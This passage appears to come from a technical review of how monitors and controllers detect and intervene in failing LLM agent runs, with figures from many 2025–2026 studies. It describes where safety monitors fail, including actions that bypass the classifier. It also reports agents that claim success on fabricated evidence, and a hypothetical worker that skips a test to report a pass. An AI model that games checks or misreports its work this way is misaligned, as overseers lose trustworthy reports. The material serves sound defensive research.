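The alarm was set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting stopped runs from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success on SWE-bench Verified only from 66.6% to 66.8%, because it disrupted almost as many runs as it recovered. Offering the restarted runs the old edits raised success to 71.8%. The saved edits probably help both the runs that would have failed and those stopped by mistake, since the latter may already contain most of a good patch. The test used 100 issues, with five runs on each.

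Restarts use more computation than the alarms save. With the alarm set to stop about 10% of good runs, success rose by three to four points for three models, and token use rose by 20.5% to 36.9%. An operator who only wants to save money can use a stricter alarm and not restart. At a target of 5% false alarms, stopping saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. The largest saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, but a rule based only on how long the run had lasted saved 11.4% for that model.

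### Failure risk and the advantage of intervening

A monitor that predicts failure estimates what will happen if the agent continues. It gives no estimate of what would happen if someone stepped in. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the missing quantity. After a prefix h, which is the run so far, the advantage of intervention i is

τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h),

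where each Q is the expected value of the final outcome under that choice, minus its costs. Like the value of computation, it compares two futures, and the probability of failure describes only one of them.

If a monitor reports only the probability of failure, the controller can't tell whether to hand off a run or quit. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing off to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. Two coding runs each have an 80% chance of failing, so the monitor reports 0.8 for both, and continuing has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In the first run, the executor has overlooked a function, and the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time. Handing off has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75, so it is the best choice. In the second, the issue is too vague for any model to succeed more than 20% of the time. Handing off has an expected score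 of at most −0.65, so the best choice is to quit.

Recalibrating the monitor can't help here, because it changes the scores but keeps their order. Both runs might move from 0.8 to 0.6, but they would still fall on the same side of any threshold. In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues found that when the failure score was above 0.7, the best choice was to intervene on 46% of prefixes and to quit on 48%, and the two kinds of prefix were mixed throughout the scale. Recalibrating the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the quality of the decisions.

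That argument depends on the designer being able to choose a new threshold. If the threshold is fixed in advance, recalibration changes how often the monitor interrupts. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, where the threshold stayed at 0.6, recalibration cut interruptions of GLM-4.7 from 2.5 to 0.73 per task, with mixed effects on success.

An ordinary log isn't enough to estimate the advantage of intervening, because it records only the option that was chosen. Zhang and colleagues therefore replay a run up to a chosen step, check that the replay matches the original, and then carry out every option from that point: continue, hand off to an expert, or quit. Some trained orchestrators use the same branching to assign credit. Zhang and colleagues branch only during development. In use, the controller picks one option based on features of the run so far.

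The experiment measured decisions by regret, the value lost compared with the best option at that step. To isolate the effect of the training label, it changed only what the predictor learned to predict and kept the same 26 features, type of predictor and method of setting thresholds. The figures are averages over 26 ALFWorld runs.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the run fails if the agent continues | 0.513 |
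| Value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of handing off over continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 |
| Value of handing off | 0.094 |
| Value of handing off and value of continuing | 0.069 |

Changing the label from failure to the value of handing off cut regret by four fifths. Using the advantage alone did somewhat worse, probably because the difference between two options can't be used to tell when both are bad and the agent should quit. On a second set of prefixes, mostly from the middle of runs, the same label change cut regret from 0.295 to 0.098.

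The expert in these tests was close to ideal, so its help was unusually valuable. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the expert after two or three steps, only the monitor that predicted both values still beat the one trained on failure.

They then tried a more realistic handoff, to GPT-5.4, on 300 new ALFWorld tasks:

| Controller | Tasks handed off | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
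| Hands off every task | 100% | 40% |
| Trained on the outcomes of each option | 35% | 45% |

The controller trained on outcomes handed off less often and succeeded more often than the failure-based one. It also received more information about the run, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label as the offline test does. The pair of agents fails most of these tasks, and the outcome-trained controller's average value, counting failures as −1, was only 0.03 above that of quitting every task at the first decision.

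The gains were much smaller on reasoning benchmarks. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the 95% interval included zero. In both cases, the intervention had the same model check its answer and respond again, which may correct too few answers for timing to matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that check with the correct answer, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. The weak self-check seems to have limited the gain on GSM8K. On HotpotQA, the failure score may already have contained most of the information the controller needed.

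Collecting the branches took about twice as much computation as collecting complete ordinary runs. In a separate test with four options, collecting only the quarter of the extra branches where the predictor was least certain kept 92% of the gain. The method also needs an environment that can be replayed exactly, so it suits a code repository much better than a conversation with a customer.

### Waiting for enough evidence

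A single suspicious step is weak evidence of failure, since successful runs also contain failed commands and repeated actions. A monitor that checks after every step also has many chances to be wrong. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by accumulating evidence until it passes a limit set in advance.

At each step t, a rule either raises an alarm (Xₜ = 1) or stays quiet (Xₜ = 0). The evidence starts at E₀ = 1 and changes by

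Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × exp(λXₜ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(λ)).

Here p₀ is the expected alarm rate in a run that needs no help, and λ, the stake, sets how much each step changes the evidence Eₜ. The monitor intervenes when Eₜ reaches 1/α.

With p₀ = 0.2, λ = 1 and α = 0.1, the denominator is 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 1.344. An alarm multiplies the evidence by 2.718 / 1.344 = 2.02, and a quiet step multiplies it by 1 / 1.344 = 0.74. Three alarms in a row bring it to 8.3 and a fourth to 16.8, past the limit of 10. Four alarms and one quiet step give 12.5, which is still past the limit, but a second quiet step lowers it to 9.3.

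The limit of 1/α comes from a fact about gambling. In a game that is fair or worse, a gambler's money doesn't grow on average, so the chance of ever turning one dollar into ten is at most 10%. The same is true of the monitor's evidence in a run that needs no help, provided the chance of an alarm never exceeds p₀, whatever has already happened. With α = 0.1, the monitor therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever intervening by mistake in such a run, no matter how often it checks.

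Real alarms come in clusters because one failed command often leads to another. Chen and colleagues therefore use a weaker assumption about the average alarm rate over a run, and allow some share of the successful runs to break it. Their guarantee adds that share, plus terms for how much the learned rule would change with different training runs.

They also learn the rule itself, from 5,356 simple conditions such as "the agent has repeated a failed action". A search joins these conditions with AND and OR to find combinations that fire much more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The chosen monitor has seven short, readable rules.

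In the experiment, a coding agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B attempted the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. Chen and colleagues used 180 runs for learning and 120 for testing, and allowed no intervention before step 50. The learned settings were very different from those in the worked example. The rule fired so often, even in successful runs, that the reference rate was 0.78. The stake was 0.33 and α was 0.01. With these settings, each alarm multiplies the evidence by only about 1.07, so it takes 73 alarms in a row to reach 100.

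The monitor intervened by stopping the run. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing test runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and saved 34.5% of tokens. The false-alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

Chen and colleagues report that the success rate among runs left to finish rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved issues fell from 22 to 19. Stopping a run without a retry has a recovery rate of zero, so by Vasudev and colleagues' formula it can never raise the overall success rate. Its benefit is saving computation, and here the tokens used per solved issue fell by about 24%.

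### The price of a false alarm

Interrupting a robot can mean putting the objects back and starting again. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) worked out how many false alarms such a robot can tolerate. They tested two models that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements, on simulated tasks such as picking up a block. At regular checkpoints, they saved the simulation's complete state and later restarted from it, 128,340 times in all. After each restart, the robot either continued immediately or first ran a short script that opened the gripper if necessary and drew back the arm.

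A checkpoint counts as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot has at least an even chance of finishing from it. The last recoverable checkpoint in a run shows how late help can still arrive. One robot model failed in 66 runs. If the robot could only continue, 14 of those runs contained a recoverable checkpoint, and the last one came at a median of step 44 out of 220. If it could also use the script, 34 runs did, and the median moved to step 64. On a deliberately weakened version of the robot, the script made recovery less likely. Whether an alarm comes too late therefore depends on what help is available.

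For a monitor that responds by resetting the robot, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive a break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p / (1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm).

The robot's failure rate p was 13.7%, so p / (1 − p) is 0.159. Costs are measured in resets, and a typical successful run is assumed to equal a tenth of a reset. One monitor, which counts the time since the arm last moved appreciably, caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133. It saved about 0.079 resets per failure, while a false alarm added about 1.24, because the robot has to be reset and do the task again. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24, or about 1%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

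Even a monitor that recognized every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the robot model. This limit is low partly because resets are assumed to be expensive, but using the monitor still produced a net loss when a successful run cost half as much as a reset. Sending the same alarms to the recovery script instead of a reset cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13. On the two main robots, no monitor was clearly better than never interrupting. One was better on a weakened robot that failed 34% of the time, as the condition on p would suggest.

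These monitors had done well on standard tests. They passed 61 of 75 comparisons on five measures of detection and timing, but none of 15 on the cost measure. Part of the reason for the gap is that every failed run in the data lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues scored only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the monitor in the example fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Any evaluation of an agent that fails by running out of time could have the same flaw.

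### Whether there is a right moment

A designer without a replayable environment might ask people to mark where an agent needed help, then train the monitor on their answers. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators marked a coding run of 56 actions using the same written instructions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.047, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

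This result comes from one run and three people, and the measure counts flags on neighboring actions as complete disagreement. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so it may not have needed help. Language models were no better at deciding when to intervene. GPT-5.4-mini, judging each action by the same instructions, never called for an intervention. The larger GPT-5.4, given the whole run so far, called for one type of intervention on 32% of actions.

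Labels can instead mark a window of steps. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a safety monitor on three points in each harmful run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. Suppose an agent is allowed to put personal records in an internal report but is about to email the report to an outsider. The agent is allowed to read the records, so an alarm then would block legitimate work. The risk becomes visible when the outside address appears, and the agent breaks the rules when it issues the command to send.

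Before the risk is visible, training rewards the monitor only for letting the agent continue. Between that point and the violation, asking the user earns the largest reward, and stopping earns half as much. At the last preventable step, only stopping is rewarded. Across five safety benchmarks, the share of unsafe cases the monitor caught minus the share of safe ones it flagged was 53 points, compared with 46.2 for the best other open monitor. GPT-5.6 Luna placed the three marks that define these windows, so they reflect one model's judgment of when the monitor should intervene.

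Timing is easier to define when the monitor enforces an explicit rule, such as not shipping goods before payment, than when it must judge whether the executor has been stuck too long, for which no such rule exists. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model only to recognize events such as "payment confirmed" and checks their order with formal logic. The monitor also estimates the risk of a future violation and can change the agent's input or replace its output before the violation happens. Monitored agents broke fewer rules and largely maintained their task performance.

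### Error rates of monitors in use

Few developers publish how often their monitors miss something or raise a false alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it should block, or tool outputs, which might contain planted instructions.

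A fast first stage decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about that action before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

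The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine cases out of 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorize overwriting the branch's history.

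A false alarm does little harm in this design, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The system brings in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Vasudev and colleagues' rollback also blocked an action and let the agent try again, but it severely hurt one model's performance. The most obvious difference is how often the two systems interrupt. At a rate of 0.4%, a false alarm comes about once in 250 actions, while Vasudev and colleagues' critic interrupted MiniMax-M2.1 nearly three times per task.

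OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer for actions that would leave its sandbox. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of these actions, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. It also reports that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. For its separate code reviewer, OpenAI deliberately accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms because, it says, people bypass a noisy tool. The break-even rate for false alarms therefore also depends on how many users will tolerate before they bypass the monitor.

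To judge a monitor by the dangerous actions it misses, we need to know how many people would miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own code. In practice, though, Claude Code users grant 97% of approval requests.

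An outside stress test had much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary, reports that in a test of 253 actions, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Ninety-three of these actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows some kinds, such as edits inside the project, without a check. Among the 160 that did, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. The test varied how precisely the user had specified the task and how much damage a mistake could do. A language model did much of the labelling, with human verification. Anthropic's own examination found the monitor weakest on vague requests, so its miss rate in use probably depends heavily on how clearly people say what the agent may do.

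## What happens when the controller is wrong

When a monitor misses a fault, the controller carries on as if the run were sound, and later steps build on the fault. The damage depends largely on how soon someone compares the record with the actual files.

### One false report

Suppose a worker on the date repair can't find where the locale setting gets lost and instead adds a line to the test runner's configuration that skips the British test. The suite now shows no failures. Comparing the test files with the originals doesn't reveal the skipped test, because those files haven't changed.

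| Step | What goes on record | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| The worker reports to the controller | All date tests pass | The runner skipped the British test |
| The controller updates its account of the run | The locale bug is fixed | The parser still returns 4 March |
| A second worker builds an import for British invoices and copies its expected test results from the code's current output | The import works and its tests pass | The new tests expect 4 March |
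| A reviewer model reads the controller's summary | Approved | Nobody has run the developer's original test |

After the third step, a correct repair of the parser would make the new tests fail, so the controller might well reject it. The reviewer adds no evidence, because the summary is based entirely on the first worker's report. The harness could expose the error at any point by running the developer's original test by name and requiring the result "passed" rather than "no failures", since a skipped test doesn't fail.

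### How often such faults occur

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a catalogue of these faults that many later studies use. Expert annotators read runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes, agreeing on the labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. A language model then applied the definitions to more runs, and the latest version covers 1,642.

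| Group | Share of labelled failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

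These are shares of the failures that the annotators and the model labelled, so they don't measure how often a system fails. One run can also contain several faults, as the date example does.

False success reports are common among coding agents. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,794 runs of seven models, each in three harnesses, on the same 89 command-line tasks. In 26% of the 1,184 failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence. Most of this fabrication (84%) began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered, so it usually followed the failure instead of causing it. In a team of agents, however, one worker's fabricated report can cause the next worker to fail.

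An agent can also submit bad work without fabricating anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 runs on 50 tasks. One of the four models submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them. A controller that treated that model's submissions as successes would have been wrong 56% of the time.

A wrong state can persist for many steps before it produces an error message. In one of Zhao, Li and colleagues' runs, the agent tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed silently, the agent assumed it had worked, and it built a whole website in the wrong folder before Git reported the problem at step 23. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay in 78 failed banking tasks. The first wrong or missing action came a median of four required steps before the end, and an average of 3.2 further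 violations followed it.

Repetition makes a false claim more persuasive. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in one agent's instructions and measured how many other agents adopted it. In chains of agents, the error passed from one agent to the next. When several agents repeated it to the same agent, each mention increased the chance that the agent would adopt it. If each mention independently had a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three mentions would have a 66% chance. In the date repair, the worker's report, the controller's account and the new tests all come from one source, although they look like three.

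Stopping too early appears to be less common than failing to stop. In MAST, premature termination accounts for 6.2% of failures, while repeated steps and unrecognized stopping conditions together account for 28.1%. Zhao, Li and colleagues recorded what agents mostly did once they were past recovery:

| Behavior | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% |
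| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |

The fabrication figure here is lower than the earlier 26% because each run counts only toward its main behavior. Repairing the wrong problem wastes the most steps because each attempt looks reasonable on its own. A controller that wrongly identifies the parser as the fault can keep issuing instructions to add special cases indefinitely.

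A team of agents can also find the right answer and then fail to give it, as Dahal and colleagues suspected their agent did on chess problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly alone but incorrectly as a chain of agents. In 23 of these, the chain wrote the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. The model working alone made the same mistake on 9 of the 72 questions that only the chain answered correctly.

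Some faults come from exchanges that the controller doesn't see. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a subagent that received a copy of the orchestrator's history, mistook it for its own instructions and started launching agents. The frameworks behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace, so its figures are little evidence about agents that keep private records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied such agents and found faults with no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another has the needed skill.

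### Finding the responsible agent and step

To repair a failed run, a controller has to know where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper calls an error decisive if correcting that step, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have turned failure into success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts.

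Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those cases through discussion.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues used three methods to have GPT-4o find the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake worked best for finding the step, but its 14.2% accuracy was barely better than the 11.6% average for random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero. The predictions were more useful in aggregate, since all three methods correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures.

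The same step-by-step method did better in *DeFA* (2026). With three other models, it found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in 59% to 61%. In those cases, the controller could remove the error by restarting from three steps before the one the method picked, and would lose at most six good steps. But most of the logs have no more than ten steps, so a margin of three on either side covers much of the run. On the longer logs alone, Zhang, Yin and colleagues' step-by-step method came within three steps only 18% of the time.

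Other successors change the method. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), A2P structures the model's reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and AgenTracer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on replayed and deliberately broken runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the faulty step more accurately by modeling how errors spread, but every method it tested was still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent responsible.

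Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, doesn't rely on experts to guess where a failure began. Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know where each failure began (*ReCast*, 2026). But *BLADE* (2026) had to remove some of the accompanying data because it revealed where the errors were. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than those agents make naturally.

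Zhao, Li and colleagues' coding runs show that a controller has little time to act. The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no recovery at about step 12, and visible evidence of failure at about step 16. In the typical run, only one step separated the decisive error from the point of no recovery.

"No recovery" means the agent didn't recover by itself. A controller with a fresh worker might have done better. The labels are also less certain than the annotators' kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 suggest, because both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. Modgil's three annotators, who labeled a run without a draft, hardly agreed.

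### Faults in the model and faults in the harness

In 57.9% of the failures in these runs, the agent made its decisive error when it had the information it needed but ignored or misread it, or acted before checking. The most common single cause was an untested assumption, at 30.7%. Gaps in knowledge or ability caused fewer of the failures, 32.8%.

The harness also affects how often the model fails. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of tasks in one harness and 40% in another. That gap is wider than the one between the best and worst models within any single harness. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) argues that many failures come from how the harness presents information, records evidence and enforces rules. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds that the model's ability drives results and that differences between frameworks shrink as models improve. Both could be true if a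 good harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses.

Often the fault lies in the combination of model and harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared how often each pairing completed its runs validly with the rate predicted from the averages for that model and that harness. The deviations changed sign from one benchmark to another, so a pairing that does better than predicted on one kind of task may do worse on another. In the date repair, the model skipped the test, but the harness let it edit the configuration and counted the skipped test as a pass. Changing the harness is probably the quicker fix.

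### How errors grow

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. In independent teams, the agents worked separately, and the harness joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator checked the workers' outputs before combining them. In decentralized teams, the agents debated, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct contact between workers.

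| Organization | "Error amplification" | Average success | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The 17.2 for independent agents in the first column estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on an analysis of the tokens in each run. It does not mean that these agents failed 17 times as often as one agent. The single agent already failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could have failed more than 1.87 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the growth in actual task failures at 1.1 to 1.3 times. The last column, calculated from the average success rates, is lower still for teams whose agents could check one another. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the amplification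 figure by itself had no significant effect on success.

Theory also rules out the literal reading. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that make independent errors, any one of which spoils the result. The team is then at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. If four agents each err 5% of the time, the team fails 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times as often as one agent. If a controller catches 60% of the errors, the team's failure rate falls to 7.8%.

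That protection depends on what the controller reads. If it receives only the workers' reports, it will catch almost no errors like the one in the date repair, where the report itself was wrong. The controller's own mistakes also reach every worker it instructs.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

**Checking the environment directly** has the strongest evidence behind it. Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company. Clearer role instructions raised success by 9.4 points, while checking the program against the user's original objective raised it by 15.6. In Liu and colleagues' robot simulation, checks written in code stopped every faulty command that had got through when the same rules were in a prompt.

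A monitor that reads only the run, by contrast, catches few doomed runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial runs and judge whether they were past recovery. It was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it caught only 18.2% of doomed runs when given the task's name alone, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten doomed runs before they passed the point of no recovery. The requirements helped because many failures look normal until someone compares them with what the user asked for.

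**Building the monitor on a different model** from the agent's is mostly untested advice. AgentTether, a system for repairing failed runs, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to diagnose agents based on other models, but its tests didn't compare this with using the same model for both. Results on separate checking tasks are mixed because models from different families share many errors.

**Reversible actions** are also recommended more than tested. None of these studies compared the same agent with and without the ability to undo its work. Undoing an action limits the damage only if the controller returns to the right place, and Who&When suggests that it often won't. Rollbacks frequently did harm in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments.

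**Limits on replanning** have indirect support. Zhao, Li and colleagues recommend a cap, though they didn't test one, because successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. A cap of five steps would cut off nearly half of the successful recoveries. AgentTether allows three guided retries. On banking tasks, the first retry produced 73.5% of all repairs with Qwen3.7-max and 83.9% with GPT-5.4, so later retries add less, but nobody compared different limits.

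The controller could use **a safe default when signals conflict**. For example, if the worker reported a pass but the test log listed a skipped test, the controller could leave the bug open and the code unmerged until someone ran that test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including tasks that test whether an agent can decline to submit, but it reports no measured benefit from such a default. The closest experiment, by Li and colleagues, added a pause for discussion whenever the planner and executor disagreed, so it doesn't show what a default would achieve.

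AgentTether's rule of least disruption is part of a larger system that, after a failed run, links steps that depend on the same data, looks for unusual stretches and has a second model write guidance for the next attempt. In 173 retries, 99% of agents were following the guidance just after they received it, but only 71% were by the fifth tool call, and fewer than half after the thirteenth.

The harness therefore also monitors the retry for repeated calls, drift from the goal and missing corrections. It intervenes only on explicit evidence, spaces out its interventions and uses the least disruptive one available, usually a note added to a tool's output. It sends the agent a new message only when the agent's reply would end the run too soon or take it off course. It stops intervening once the agent has made the expected corrections.

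Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.7-max on 123 customer-service tasks that the agent had already failed once:

| Method | Retail (26) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 88.5% | 57.1% | 26.5% | 43.1% |
| Retry after the agent's own reflection | 88.5% | 71.4% | 26.5% | 44.7% |
| AgentTether's guidance only | 92.3% | 78.6% | 47.0% | 60.2% |
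| Guidance and interventions | 96.2% | 78.6% | 59.0% | 69.1% |

On banking tasks, the interventions rescued 13 runs and spoiled 3 (p = 0.021). On airline tasks, they rescued 2 and spoiled 2. The full system used about 13% fewer tokens than retrying without feedback.

These conditions favor intervention. Every task had already failed once, so the agent had few successes to disrupt. The second model also had the benchmark's evidence of failure, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. No version intervened without the restraints, so the gain can't be attributed to the rule of least disruption. The diagnosis may not be very precise. The step it ranked as most likely to be at fault was a median of 5.5 steps from the first violation, compared with 6.0 for a simple rule based on recency.

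### One agent instead of several

A more radical safeguard is to avoid handoffs altogether. Tran and Kiela give this idea a mathematical form. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Processing can't add information about Y, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that makes perfect use of C can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only M.

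Both parts of that argument can fail. Real models lose track of details in long contexts, so a team that filters the material may help. Workers can also gather facts that weren't in C, for example by opening a file or running a test.

Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, without tools. Each system had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The table averages four models on two benchmarks:

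| Token limit | Single agent | Chain of agents | Best of the five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

The teams outperformed the single agent only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 10,000, the best team almost matched the single agent. The limits exclude prompts, and the token counts for Gemini are approximate. In a separate test with Qwen3-30B, the chain clearly outperformed the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random words, but the single agent still did better when they only added irrelevant sentences.

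Kim and colleagues' comparison does include tools, and there the task matters much more:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Central control | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

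Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news, but crafting an item in Minecraft does not. A single agent did it in three steps, while a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check an inventory that everyone could already see. Teams tended to help less, or hurt performance, once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The software and command-line results are rough because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

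The centrally controlled teams in Kim and colleagues' study must have used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, although the paper describes the budgets as equal. Their success rates were almost the same, but the single agent had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and the teams had 21.5. This strengthens the case for a single agent wherever the scores are close, and it is unclear how much of the gain on financial analysis came from extra computation. *CuriousTogether* (2026) also divided scores by tokens, and found that a single agent did better on question answering while teams did better on writing stories and reducing stereotypes.

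The date repair is closer to crafting than to financial analysis, because each finding determines where to look next. One agent would probably do it better than a team. But a single agent can still report false results. Fabricated successes turned up in Zhao, Li and colleagues' coding runs even without handoffs between workers. So the harness should run the developer's original test before it accepts the fix, even when there is only one agent.
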